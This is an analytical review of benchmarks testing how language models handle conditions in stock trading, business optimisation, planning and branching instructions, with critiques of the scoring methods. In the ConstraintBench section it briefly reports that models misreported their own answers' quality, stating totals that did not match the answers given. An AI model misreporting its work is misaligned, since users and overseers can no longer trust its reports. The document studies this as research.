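| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.7% | 82.0% | 0.50 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 56.8% | 84.3% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 70.9% | 0.53 |
| Nova Pro | 36.8% | 71.7% | 0.42 |
| Nova Flash | 26.4% | 63.5% | 0.45 |

Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored high, so models from companies other than OpenAI can do this task. It is harder to explain why Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low. Hwang and colleagues suggest that better general performance doesn't necessarily mean better conditional decision-making.

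A simpler explanation may be that both Claude 4.5 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered immediately, as GPT-4.1 did. These three models can answer with or without reasoning. The researchers write that they set reasoning effort to medium, but they don't report how much reasoning each model produced, so the setting may have had no effect on these three. Their scores are in the range one would expect from models answering without reasoning. The length of their outputs would show whether they reasoned.

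### Why the best models still break variable conditions

GPT-5 broke 19 variable conditions, eight contextual conditions and no allocation conditions. The best models meet variable conditions only about 90–94% of the time, hardly better than GPT-4.1. A model that can keep a running total should be able to follow an instruction such as "except for Tesla", so the test may be the cause of these failures.

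Industry labels may cause some failures. Two of the six variable templates restrict purchases by industry, and the benchmark uses a standard classification that doesn't always match everyday usage. It puts Google and Meta under "communication service" and Amazon under "consumer discretionary". A model told to buy only information technology stocks could reasonably choose Google and still fail, unless the stock data in its prompt included the official labels.

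Empty answers are another possible explanation. A model is supposed to return an empty list when it sees no profitable purchase. That list can break a variable condition, but it spends no money, so it stays within any budget. GPT-5's perfect allocation score would fit this explanation if the allocation conditions were budgets. But if they were minimum numbers of shares, as in the printed template, an empty list would break them too, so GPT-5 could not have returned one and still scored perfectly.

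The other models' low allocation scores suggest that there was a budget. A minimum would be easier to follow because it requires no arithmetic, yet GPT-4.1 failed 30% of these conditions. But GPT-4.1 might also have misread the ambiguous wording of a minimum, so the scores don't show whether there was a budget.

Some failures to meet variable conditions could also come from the other conditions. Suppose a model must buy more than four kinds of stock, all of which rose on each of the last three days, and only five stocks qualify. If it overlooks one, it can either buy only four kinds, which breaks the variable condition, or add a stock that doesn't qualify, which breaks the contextual one. Success rates for each template, and for each pair of templates, would help separate these explanations.

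### Does obeying the conditions cost profit?

Hwang and colleagues also measure how profitable the purchases that met all the conditions were. They use normalized utility (NU), which is 0 for the day's least profitable feasible purchase and 1 for the most profitable. In the main experiment, the models' averages lie between about 0.44 and 0.56. The reasoning models tend to have higher DSRs and lower NUs than the others. The researchers suggest that non-reasoning models give up some adherence to the conditions for profit.

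NU can't show this directly, because it leaves out the days on which a model broke a condition. Breaking a condition on Tuesday doesn't raise the NU of a purchase on Thursday.

The models' averages also cover very different sets of days. Llama-3.1-8B's NU comes from 27 days and GPT-5-mini's from 229. If daily scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone could move an average of 27 scores up or down by 0.11, nearly the whole range of the models' averages. Hwang and colleagues attribute Llama's high NU to a few easy cases.

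The pattern is also weaker among the eight later models, where the correlation between DSR and NU is about −0.4. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. The two Nova models, which the researchers class as non-reasoning, have an average NU of 0.44, slightly below the reasoning models' 0.46.

A deeper problem is that NU compares a decision made in the morning with the best purchase chosen with knowledge of the closing prices. A sensible choice can therefore score much lower than a careless one. Even a perfect reasoner would score far below 1 if the data in the prompt were of little use for predicting that day's prices.

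*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) suggests that very little can be learned from such data. The study tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 91 simulated runs on large US stocks. For each purchase or sale, Wang substituted a random stock from the same industry on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. A model with no skill would beat half of the random choices on average. On average, the models' decisions beat 54% of them, and showed no sign of generally ranking near the top.

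Wang also had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each day's headlines. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The correlation was statistically significant, but trading costs of less than 0.03% each way would have wiped out the profit from trading on the ratings.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025), which had models trade in live markets, reaches a more favorable conclusion. It found that making the same trades several days later would have lowered returns, and argues that the models therefore weren't guessing at random. Wang's results are partly compatible with this, since the models there clearly responded to news and preferred stocks with good headlines. But models can respond to current information and still pick stocks no better than chance, and only Wang's method compares their picks with random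 ones.

Hwang and colleagues report no such comparison, so we cannot tell whether an NU of 0.5 is good or bad. In the earlier three-share example, that score was slightly worse than random choice.

NU also depends on how much a model spends. Suppose the best feasible purchase gains $30 and the worst loses $20. A model that spends its whole budget and gains $5 has an NU of 0.5. If it buys half as much of the same stocks, it gains $2.50 and its NU falls to 0.45. So on days when its stocks rise, a model that leaves a safe margin under the budget will have a lower NU than one that spends every dollar on an equally good choice of stocks, which could make the more careful model look worse at picking stocks.

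### Asking for up to 16 purchases

The researchers also asked five models to propose up to 16 different purchases in one answer, to find out whether models can't construct good purchases or just don't produce them on the first attempt. As the number of proposals rose, most models became more likely to include at least one feasible purchase, and the NU of the best feasible one went up. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a model making a single proposal puts feasibility ahead of profit, and that making more proposals lets it find better purchases.

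The rise in NU doesn't establish this, because the researchers picked the best proposal using the closing prices, which a trader choosing in the morning wouldn't have. Even with random proposals, the best score would rise as the number of proposals grew. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best would average 0.67 with two proposals, 0.8 with four and 0.94 with 16.

The rise in feasibility is more useful, since a program can check each proposal against a budget or a price history before the market opens and keep one that meets every condition. More attempts help only if the model's mistakes vary. At Llama-3.1-8B's DSR of 10.8%, 16 independent attempts would include a feasible purchase about 84% of the time. But Hwang and colleagues found that some models still failed to produce one even with more attempts. A model that misreads a condition may repeat the mistake in every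 proposal.

### Purchases that break the rules

Hwang and colleagues scored purchases that broke a condition by normalized return (NR), which is based on profit per dollar. The models averaged between roughly 0.34 and 0.64, and reasoning models scored higher than the others. The researchers infer that reasoning models balance a condition against profit when they break it, whereas the other models achieve neither aim.

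This comparison is based on very few purchases for the best models. GPT-5-mini broke a condition on 22 days and GPT-5 on 27, compared with 122 for GPT-4.1. Most of GPT-5's failures involved variable conditions, and it never failed an allocation condition, the type GPT-4.1 handled worst.

Overspending doesn't raise profit per dollar, so NR can't show whether a model gained by exceeding its budget. If the price rises, someone who buys ten shares instead of five doubles the total profit, but the return on each dollar stays the same. Buying a forbidden stock can raise NR, but a high return doesn't show why the model bought it. The model may have deliberately ignored the condition, or it may have misread the data and been lucky.

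A tester could check whether a model breaks a condition for profit by removing the condition and rerunning the same trading day. If the model buys the same forbidden stock both times, the condition probably didn't affect its choice. If it switches from a permitted stock to a forbidden one once the condition is removed, the condition was affecting its choice. The model's written reasoning might help explain a violation, but it may not reflect how the model decided.

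Wang's study compared runs with and without an instruction to hold at least 30% cash when the market was uncertain or investors were avoiding risk. Adding the instruction reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's money in stocks by an average of 30 percentage points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs. This is good evidence that the rule affected the model's decisions, and it doesn't depend on whether the model could predict prices. However, the average doesn't show that the model obeyed the rule every time the condition was met.

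### How to repair the profit score

The most important addition would be a random baseline for each case. A program could draw 1,000 feasible purchases at random, each with the same total cost and number of stocks as the model's purchase, and report how many the model beat. Matching the cost would keep a model from being marked down for poor stock selection when it had only spent cautiously. The random purchases would also need to meet the same conditions, so that a model wouldn't gain or lose because its permitted stocks happened to do well or badly.

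Pairs of models should also be compared only on days when both met all the conditions. For GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, that would leave at most 27 days, which is probably too few for a useful comparison, but many other pairs share far more. Running each model several times would also help. Wang found that the total returns of two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 was only 8.7 points.

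These changes would make NU fairer, but the model would still have to predict the stock market. A tester could measure how well it optimises under conditions by putting each share's expected gain in the prompt, as in the three-share example. The model would then have the information it needed to work out the best purchase, so a low score would mean that it had missed a better answer.

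## Optimisation and planning tasks with provable answers

If a prompt contains everything that determines the best action, it is easy to tell whether a wrong answer breaks a condition or meets every condition but is worse than another feasible action. In the three-share example, the buyer knew every expected gain, so a feasible purchase that gained $9 when $12 was available can't be blamed on bad luck, as it could be with real shares.

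For larger problems, a tester needs a program that can prove which answer is best. Many such programs use branch and bound, which divides the possible actions into groups and discards any group that can't contain a better answer than the best one found so far. In the share example, where the conditions rule out B, suppose the program has found that buying two C and two A gains $12. A purchase with at most one C can gain at most $11, because one C gains $5 and the remaining $600 buys six A. The program can discard all those purchases without checking each one. Three C would exceed the budget, and two C leave only enough money for two A, so $12 is the best possible gain.

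### Two hundred business problems

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 200 business problems built using Gurobi, a solver of this type. It has 20 problems in each of ten domains, including staff shifts, delivery routes, factory production and investment portfolios. A language model wrote each scenario, and the researchers kept it only if Gurobi found an answer and proved it optimal.

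In one facility location problem, a car-parts company must decide which distribution centres to open and which dealerships each will supply. Every centre has a capacity, a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and each dealership must be within 50 units of distance of its centre. The problem also includes rules such as "If ChromeCove Airport is opened, PistonPort East must also be opened". This is a branching rule with one branch, and it applies only if the model itself chooses to open ChromeCove Airport.

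The model gets one attempt, without a solver or other tools. A separate program checks the answer against every constraint and recalculates the cost or profit. The feasibility rate is the same measure as the DSR. A feasible answer counts as optimal if its cost or profit is within 0.1% of Gurobi's. The table gives the scores from February 2026. "Quality" is the average percentage of the optimum that feasible answers reached.

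| Model | Feasible | Quality of feasible answers | Feasible and optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 95.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 93.8% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 94.0% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 89.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 96.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 94.8% | 8.5% |

All six models could reason at length before answering, so these failures don't come from answering immediately, as GPT-4.1 did in the stock benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no usable answer on 13 tasks, probably because it used up its output limit on reasoning. Without those tasks, its feasibility rate would be 52%.

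Tso and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with feasibility. The support for this conclusion depends on how close to the optimum an answer needs to be. With a 0.1% threshold, GPT-5.2-pro gave 70 infeasible answers, 69 that were feasible but not optimal, and 61 that were optimal, so the two kinds of failure were about equally common. The conclusion is much stronger if being within 5% is good enough. Averaged over the six models, 46% of answers were infeasible and only 16% were feasible but more than 5% from the optimum.

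The researchers also warn against reading too much into the high quality scores. For many hard problems, it is easy to reach 90–95% of the optimum once an answer is feasible, and the difficult part is closing the remaining gap. The percentage can also make a poor choice look good. If the cheapest permitted plan costs $100,000 and the most expensive costs $112,000, the worst permitted plan would still have a quality of 88%.

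Models sometimes misreported how good their own answers were. On 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks, depending on the model, the total the model reported didn't match the answer it gave.

### Independent and interacting constraints

Feasibility varied far more between domains than between models. The next table shows averages over the six models. The median gap is the typical distance of a feasible answer from the optimum.

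| Domain | Feasible | Feasible and optimal | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0.0% | 9.41% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Order fulfilment | 79.2% | 10.8% | 1.16% |
| Job-shop scheduling | 76.7% | 34.2% | 1.32% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Portfolio | 66.7% | 10.0% | 1.11% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0.0% | 9.85% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
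| Project planning | 8.3% | 2.5% | 4.35% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0.0% | 7.04% |

The crew assignment figure comes from one feasible answer in 120 attempts. Tso and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how constraints interact. Two constraints are independent if a model can satisfy each one without affecting the other. "Make at most 40 chairs" and "make at least ten tables" are independent because any permitted number of chairs can be combined with any permitted number of tables. If the chairs and tables must also share 100 planks, each extra table leaves fewer planks for chairs, so the model has to choose the two numbers together.

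Crew assignment has many such links. Suppose a builder needs ten hours of wiring and eight hours of painting. Ana can do both, Ben can only wire and Cal can only paint, and nobody may work more than an hour longer than anyone else. A natural start is to give Ana and Ben five hours of wiring each and Cal all the painting. This covers the work, but Cal works three hours more than the others. Moving two hours of painting to Ana leaves her with seven hours and Ben with five, which is still too uneven. Ana then has to pass an hour of wiring to Ben, so that all three work six hours. Correcting the painting hours meant changing the wiring hours too, although the wiring had been split evenly.

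This can't be the whole explanation, because facility location also has interacting constraints and the highest feasibility rate. The domains differ in many other ways, including the form of the answer. In nearly every project planning task, the model was marked wrong for scheduling some job for too few periods. Tso and colleagues describe this as a systematic misreading of durations, but the cause could simply be a counting convention. A three-period job that starts in period 1 ends in period 3 if the end period counts as working time, and in period 4 if it doesn't. In bin packing, the most common error was naming a bin that didn't exist, such as "b2-1", by which the model may have meant the first copy of bin b2. If these explanations are right, a clearer prompt might raise feasibility in both domains without any improvement in reasoning.

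Other errors look more like real failures to apply a condition. In vehicle routing, models built sensible routes but missed customers' delivery times. In portfolio problems, they optimised for returns and neglected rules such as a minimum share in defensive assets. In facility location, they often opened slightly too many centres and exceeded the budget.

Facility location is also odd because none of its 102 feasible answers was optimal, and the closest was 0.8% from the optimum. The researchers suggest that models use rules of thumb, such as opening cheap centres and assigning nearby customers to them. Another possible cause is that the printed formula lets Gurobi split a customer's demand between centres, while the sample prompt requires exactly one centre per customer. If the researchers ran Gurobi with that formula, its cost would sometimes be lower than any permitted answer could achieve.

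A larger test suggests that the type of constraint matters more than the number. Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, asked 13 models to write out schedules for 1,132 standard problems without tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with 55.9% of its schedules feasible. Its job-shop schedules were feasible 98% of the time, although those problems average 696 constraints. Its single-mode project schedules were feasible only 22% of the time, with an average of 322 constraints.

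One likely reason is that each machine in a job shop handles one operation at a time. A model only has to track when each machine and each job will next be free, and it can delay an operation until both are. In project scheduling, several activities can share a resource up to a limit, so the model has to add up how much of the resource is in use at each moment.

### Adding one sentence

Comparisons between domains change many things at once. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) instead adds one sentence to each existing planning problem it uses. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. In CoinCollector, a player moves through a house to find a coin. The researchers wrote 100 sentences for each domain, in four categories, and paired each sentence with one problem.

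Suppose a red block is on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. The robot can unstack red, put it down, pick up blue and stack it on red. The four categories change this problem as follows:

| Category | Added sentence, in paraphrase | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | All three blocks start on the table | Only the last two moves remain |
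| Goal | All three blocks should end on the table | Only the first two moves remain |
| Action | After moving red, move yellow immediately | The robot must also lift yellow and put it down |
| State | No stack may ever be taller than one block | No plan exists |

The researchers tested six models, including the older DeepSeek-R1, and ran one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both thinking and non-thinking modes. When the prompt included the extra sentence, the average share of correct plans across these seven settings fell from 66% to 32% in BlocksWorld and from 85% to 45% in CoinCollector.

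They also tested having the model translate the problem into a formal language, so that a solver could find the plan. The table compares direct planning with one version of this method, in which the model first writes the original problem in PDDL, a standard planning language, and then edits it to include the new sentence. Each arrow goes from the score without the new sentence to the score with it. The last two problem sets are BlocksWorld with 50 blocks, and BlocksWorld with meaningless names for every object and action.

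| Model | Problems | Planning directly | Writing PDDL for a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | BlocksWorld | 98% → 59% | 97% → 74% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | CoinCollector | 93% → 57% | 88% → 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 50 blocks | 97% → 42% | 71% → 43% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Meaningless names | 88% → 25% | 100% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | BlocksWorld | 92% → 48% | 66% → 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | CoinCollector | 84% → 48% | 58% → 38% |
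| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 50 blocks | 68% → 25% | 26% → 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | Meaningless names | 33% → 12% | 99% → 33% |

The solver did not reliably help. With the extra sentence, Gemini-3-Flash did better using PDDL on two of the four sets and about equally well on the others, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse on two and better on one. The solver helped most clearly when the names were meaningless and a model couldn't rely on familiar BlocksWorld solutions, but DeepSeek-V3.2 lost most of that advantage once it had to encode the extra sentence.

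These drops reflect more than difficulty with following conditions. Only action and state constraints restrict which plans are allowed. Initial constraints change the scenario and goal constraints change the goal, so both can contradict the original description. The prompt places the new sentence after that description, and when the two conflict, the model has to infer that the new sentence overrides the earlier text. Some of the altered problems have no solution, and recognizing that is a different skill from planning.

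A plan can also be correct by accident, since "Do not stack block1 on top of block2" has no effect if the plan would never have done so anyway. The researchers could have measured how often this happens by checking how many of the original plans also satisfied the added instruction.

### Is it the condition or the extra text?

*OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of change to the same problems, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for the main results. Rewriting a problem in more difficult language had little effect on accuracy. Adding a fixed amount to the objective, such as a compulsory ten-kilometre detour on any delivery route, also had little effect, even though the model had to include that amount in its total to be marked correct. Adding simple constraints substantially reduced accuracy, both when the model worked in text and when it wrote code for a solver.

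In one problem with these constraints, a hiker was packing the most valuable items into a backpack. The hiker had to take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 reduced the backpack's capacity by 2 kg.

The result with the solver is more informative because the solver does the searching and arithmetic, so if accuracy still falls, the model has probably written down the wrong problem. Chen and colleagues found that some failures involved omitted constraints. They suggest that models rely on familiar textbook versions of these problems, which is plausible, although they didn't test it by training a model on the altered versions.

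Errors like these are easy to miss. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) explains that solver code can run without errors even when it leaves out a constraint. It cites one evaluation in which a model captured only half of the constraints but still reached the exact optimal value, because the missing ones happened not to change that value.

A formal language suited to the problem can help a model a lot. *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* tested this with Qwen3.5-27B in August 2026. The model produced feasible schedules 23.7% of the time when it answered directly, 21.7% when it wrote general solver code, and 55.3% when it used a language designed for scheduling.

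The way a problem is presented can also affect performance. Sharma and Sharma changed the theme, phrasing and order of the constraints together on a matched set of 470 problems, and GPT-5.5's feasibility fell from 84.0% to 61.5%. The underlying problems were identical, so a harder search can't explain the drop. Their problems often contain hundreds of constraints, which may explain why presentation mattered more than it did for Chen and colleagues.

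### What happens as problems grow

Chen and colleagues also measured how feasibility changed with problem size. They tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with text alone, with Python but no dedicated optimisation solver, and with a solver. Each cell gives the share of answers that were feasible, then the share with the correct optimum.

| Problem | Size | Text alone | With Python | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
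| Shortest round trip | Easy | 73% / 58% | 87% / 85% | 98% / 92% |
| Shortest round trip | Hard | 64% / 2% | 52% / 44% | 88% / 80% |
| Backpack | Easy | 94% / 89% | 99% / 88% | 100% / 92% |
| Backpack | Hard | 62% / 46% | 87% / 79% | 100% / 96% |
| Network flow | Easy | 40% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Network flow | Hard | 0% / 0% | 75% / 75% | 100% / 100% |

With text alone, increasing the problem size caused different failures in different problems. On round trips, feasibility fell by only nine points, but the model almost stopped finding the shortest route. Any order that visits each city once is feasible, so a model can produce a valid route without searching for a good one. The researchers saw DeepSeek-V3.2 list every route when there were few cities, then switch to shortcuts, such as always visiting the nearest city next, when there were more.

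In the network flow problems, a company ships goods from warehouses to shops. Every shipment counts towards both a warehouse's total and a shop's total, so correcting one total can make another wrong. On the hard problems, the model found no feasible answers in text, but 75% of its answers were feasible when it used Python. This suggests that the model interpreted many of the constraints correctly but couldn't carry out the calculations in text.

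### Newer models that obey the conditions but choose poorly

*AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, August 2026) found almost the reverse of the ConstraintBench pattern. It tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 240 problems such as assigning jobs to vehicles. The model had to gather the facts through information tools with a limited budget and then submit one decision, without a solver or the ability to run code.

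GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions were feasible 97.5% of the time but optimal only 38.2%. Claude Opus 4.8's were feasible 96.3% of the time and optimal 38.6%. Missing information explains little of the gap between feasible and optimal decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol collected enough facts to work out the best answer in 90% of its runs, but 56% of those runs still ended in a feasible but suboptimal decision. In one, it chose a route with a shorter travel time than the best route but much higher transfer costs, which made the total 63% worse.

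Results again depended heavily on the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol found the best answer every time when choosing tickets that covered a set of requirements exactly, and 94% of the time when assigning jobs to vehicles. It succeeded 1.4% of the time when choosing a transit route where the cost of each leg depended on the previous leg.

Without scores for the newer models on the older problems, it is hard to separate progress in satisfying constraints between February and August 2026 from the effect of changing the test. In the SCHEDBench results, which also date from August, GPT-5.5 still failed on feasibility in 44% of problems.

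### Why the trading results look different

In the stock benchmark, GPT-5-mini met all the conditions on 91% of days, yet every model's average NU was close to 0.5. In ConstraintBench, the best model gave feasible answers on only 65% of tasks, but those answers reached 95% of the optimum. The results differ largely because the two benchmarks use different tests.

The stock benchmark has three conditions per case, which usually leave many acceptable purchases. Business problems tend to have more constraints, which give a model more chances to fail. GPT-5-mini met 97.1% of individual conditions. If its failures were independent, it would produce a feasible answer in 92% of cases with three conditions but only 41% with 30. A model could therefore be equally reliable on each condition in both tests and still have very different feasibility rates. Interacting constraints would widen the difference.

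The objectives also differ. A business problem includes every cost, so a model can work out which feasible plan is cheapest, whereas a trader has to guess the closing prices.

The two quality scores also use different scales. In the earlier example, where permitted plans cost between $100,000 and $112,000, a plan costing $105,000 has a quality of 95%. Its NU is only 0.58, because its cost is just slightly closer to the cheapest plan's than to the most expensive plan's. This difference in scale may explain some of the contrast between "near-optimal" plans and "middling" trades.

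The market's unpredictability doesn't rule out poor choices by the trading models, though. Xu and colleagues found that models with all the facts they needed were highly obedient but still made many poor choices. The models in the stock benchmark could have the same weakness, and the noise in daily prices would hide it.

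## Tests of instructions with branches and many conditions

Most constraints in the business and planning problems apply in every case. With a branching rule ("if P, do A; otherwise do B"), a model also has to work out which part of the instruction applies. For example, a shop might give its email assistant this instruction: "If the customer asks for a refund, check the purchase date. If they bought the item in the last 30 days, approve the refund in under 50 words; otherwise, offer store credit. If the customer doesn't ask for a refund, thank them in one sentence."

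On March 20, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle they bought on March 3. The assistant has to find this rule among the shop's other instructions and check its two conditions. The customer wants a refund and bought the kettle 17 days ago, so the approval branch applies. The assistant has to approve the refund in under 50 words and ignore the branches about store credit and thanks.

The assistant can go wrong at any of these steps. If it writes an 80-word approval, it has taken the right branch but carried it out badly. If it approves the refund and also offers store credit, it has mixed two branches. If it only offers credit, it may have misread the date, miscounted the days, or judged the date correctly and still taken the wrong branch. The email would be the same in each of these last three cases.

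### Nested branches in 2024

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, an early test of such instructions. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions for grading the replies. Some instructions only combine requirements, such as a summary in bullet points and within 100 words. Others contain a branching rule, which the paper calls a "selection", and some nest one selection inside another, as the refund instruction does. The table shows results for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

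| Structure of the instruction | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Requirements added together | 84.5% |
| One selection | 68.2% |
| One selection, plus added requirements | 65.1% |
| Two nested selections | 37.7% |
| Two nested selections, plus added requirements | 51.5% |

Part of this drop comes from the grading, because a model that takes the wrong branch automatically fails every requirement of the right one. If the shop's assistant wrongly offered store credit in 30 words, the grading would count two failures, one for the choice of branch and one for the 50-word limit on approvals, even though the reply was under 50 words.

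The rows also contain different instructions, and some sets seem harder than others. Adding requirements to two nested selections shouldn't make them easier, yet the score rises from 37.7% to 51.5%. When Wen and colleagues instead grouped the instructions containing selections by nesting depth, scores fell less steeply. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 66.1% at one level to 47.5% at three or more, and GPT-4's fell from 81.5% to 69.4%.

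The researchers' figures suggest that choosing the right branch was a bigger problem than carrying it out, although the researchers suspect that irrelevant branches interfere with execution. GPT-4 chose correctly about 82% of the time and met about 77% of all requirements in instructions with selections, so it lost few points after a correct choice. However, the two figures cover slightly different sets of instructions. The grader also counted a branch as chosen only if the reply completed its task, so some of the recorded wrong choices may be poor execution.

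While building the test, Wen and colleagues found that their annotators had made the first branch the correct one in about 70% of two-branch instructions, so a model that always took the first branch would have done well. They wrote more versions of each instruction so that every branch was correct equally often. One instruction is to describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. The original version uses the Mona Lisa, and a second uses a painting of a galloping horse.

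For nested selections, GPT-4 got every version right in only 14.9% of cases. This standard is strict. With three versions and four requirements in each, a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement would pass only 28% of the time.

Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to choose the branch in one message and carry it out in the next didn't help. On the most deeply nested selections, its score fell from 47.5% to 41.1%. The researchers think errors accumulated over the conversation.

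The Ohio State University flight-booking test, GroundCocoa, used multiple choice instead of written replies. The best model tested, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the right flight at most 67% of the time in results published in April 2025. This format lets a model reject some flights without working out which branch applies. For example, it can rule out a flight that breaks a requirement for every day of the week without checking the traveller's separate preferences for Friday and Saturday.

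Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3.5-Turbo. On a later test with much longer instructions, GPT-4o followed 21% of them correctly and GPT-5 followed 85%.

### Instructions made from computer code

The later test, LogicIFEval, comes from *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). ComplexBench relies on a language model to grade most replies, and its grading agreed with human graders on 88% of questions. LogicIFEval avoids this problem by starting from computer code, which gives an exact answer for every input.

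The test starts with solutions to programming-contest problems and replaces meaningful names with labels such as "n" and "A", so that a model can't recognize the problem. A language model, o4-mini, makes the code more complicated, adds counters called state trackers, which record things like how often the program enters an "if" block, and then turns the code into step-by-step instructions in English. Running the code on test inputs gives the correct outputs and counts. The model being tested receives only the English instructions and an input, and has to work through them in text without running any code.

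For the refund rule, the code might process ten emails and return the total amount refunded. A tracker could count how many purchase dates the code checked. An assistant that skipped one check might still get the total right, but its count would be one too low.

The benchmark has 426 instructions, averaging 662 words each. Together they contain 2,253 conditional statements and 2,049 loops (steps that the model must repeat). To pass an instruction, a model has to get every output and every tracker right on all of the instruction's test inputs, about seven in total. Computer scientists checked a sample of 136 instructions and judged that 97% described the code fully and correctly. The table gives scores from August 2025.

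| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 74.1% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 89.4% | 84.8% | 72.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 81.7% | 75.9% | 51.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 58.6% | 39.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without reasoning | 69.0% | 37.9% | 24.5% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 38.7% | 17.9% | 5.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 19.7% | 4.1% | 2.9% | 8.9% |

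The low scores come partly from the strict pass mark. If GPT-4o's failures were independent, its 21% pass rate on instructions would mean it got about 80% of individual test inputs right.

Claude 4 Sonnet was tested both with and without reasoning, a comparison that the stock-trading benchmark lacked. Reasoning raised its score by 26 percentage points. Every model was told to work through the steps in writing, so the gain probably comes from more than having room to calculate. Zhang and colleagues examined cases that only the reasoning version got right and found that it had either solved the problem while thinking or written a detailed plan first.

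They also had GPT-4.1 sort the errors of several models into types. "Control flow" errors, such as taking the wrong branch, repeating a loop the wrong number of times or returning from a step incorrectly, made up 53.5% of the errors of Gemma-3-27B, an open model. Losing track of a counter or another stored value accounted for 38.8% of Claude 4 Sonnet's errors and 32.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Misreading the instruction was also common. Leaving out a step or doing steps in the wrong order mostly accounted for less than 10% of errors.

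One control flow error shows why the trackers matter. A routine had to check whether an item pointed to itself and, if it didn't, run again on the item it pointed to. The model skipped one of these repeat runs but still gave the correct final answer. The mistake showed only in its count of runs, which was 12 instead of 13.

The error types overlap, so these percentages are only a rough guide. In one case labelled as a problem of order, the model left a loop before its last round, which could just as well be a control flow error. One kind of mistake can also lead to another. If the shop's assistant wrongly calculates that March 3 was 47 days ago, it will correctly follow the rule for old purchases and offer store credit, but the reply will be wrong because of the subtraction. Zhang and colleagues removed test inputs with very large numbers to reduce arithmetic errors, but the instructions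 still involve plenty of arithmetic.

### Adding branches and moving the right one

Long instructions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what makes one harder than another. *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) changes one feature of the instructions at a time. It has about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos. Some instructions have branches, and the model has to find the branch whose condition is true of the video and follow it.

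The researchers had a model write false conditions by negating a true statement or changing a detail in it, such as "keyboard" to "screen". They took a set of instructions with three conditions and an "otherwise" branch. In one experiment, they kept the correct branch and added false ones. In another, they moved the correct branch among the others. The table shows how often each model carried out the task in the correct branch.

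| Model | Two branches | Three | Four | Correct one first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 68.1% | 59.4% | 59.4% | 76.5% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.7% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 58.0% | 50.7% | 39.1% | 70.6% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.7% | 46.4% | 36.2% | 33.3% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
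| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 43.9% | 30.4% | 17.4% | 23.5% | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 43.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 37.7% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 45.1% | 21.6% | 15.7% |

The percentages fit about 69 instructions in the first experiment and 51 in the second, so differences of a few points mean little.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models become less reliable when they have more conditions to compare. However, their results don't show that extra branches confuse a model, because extra branches also make a lucky guess less likely. A model that knew the right branch in a third of cases and guessed in the rest would score 67% with two branches, 56% with three and 50% with four. Gemini 3 Flash's scores fall slightly less than that as branches are added. The two weakest models on four branches, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Gemma-4-E4B, score below the 50%, 33%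 and 25% expected from guessing alone.

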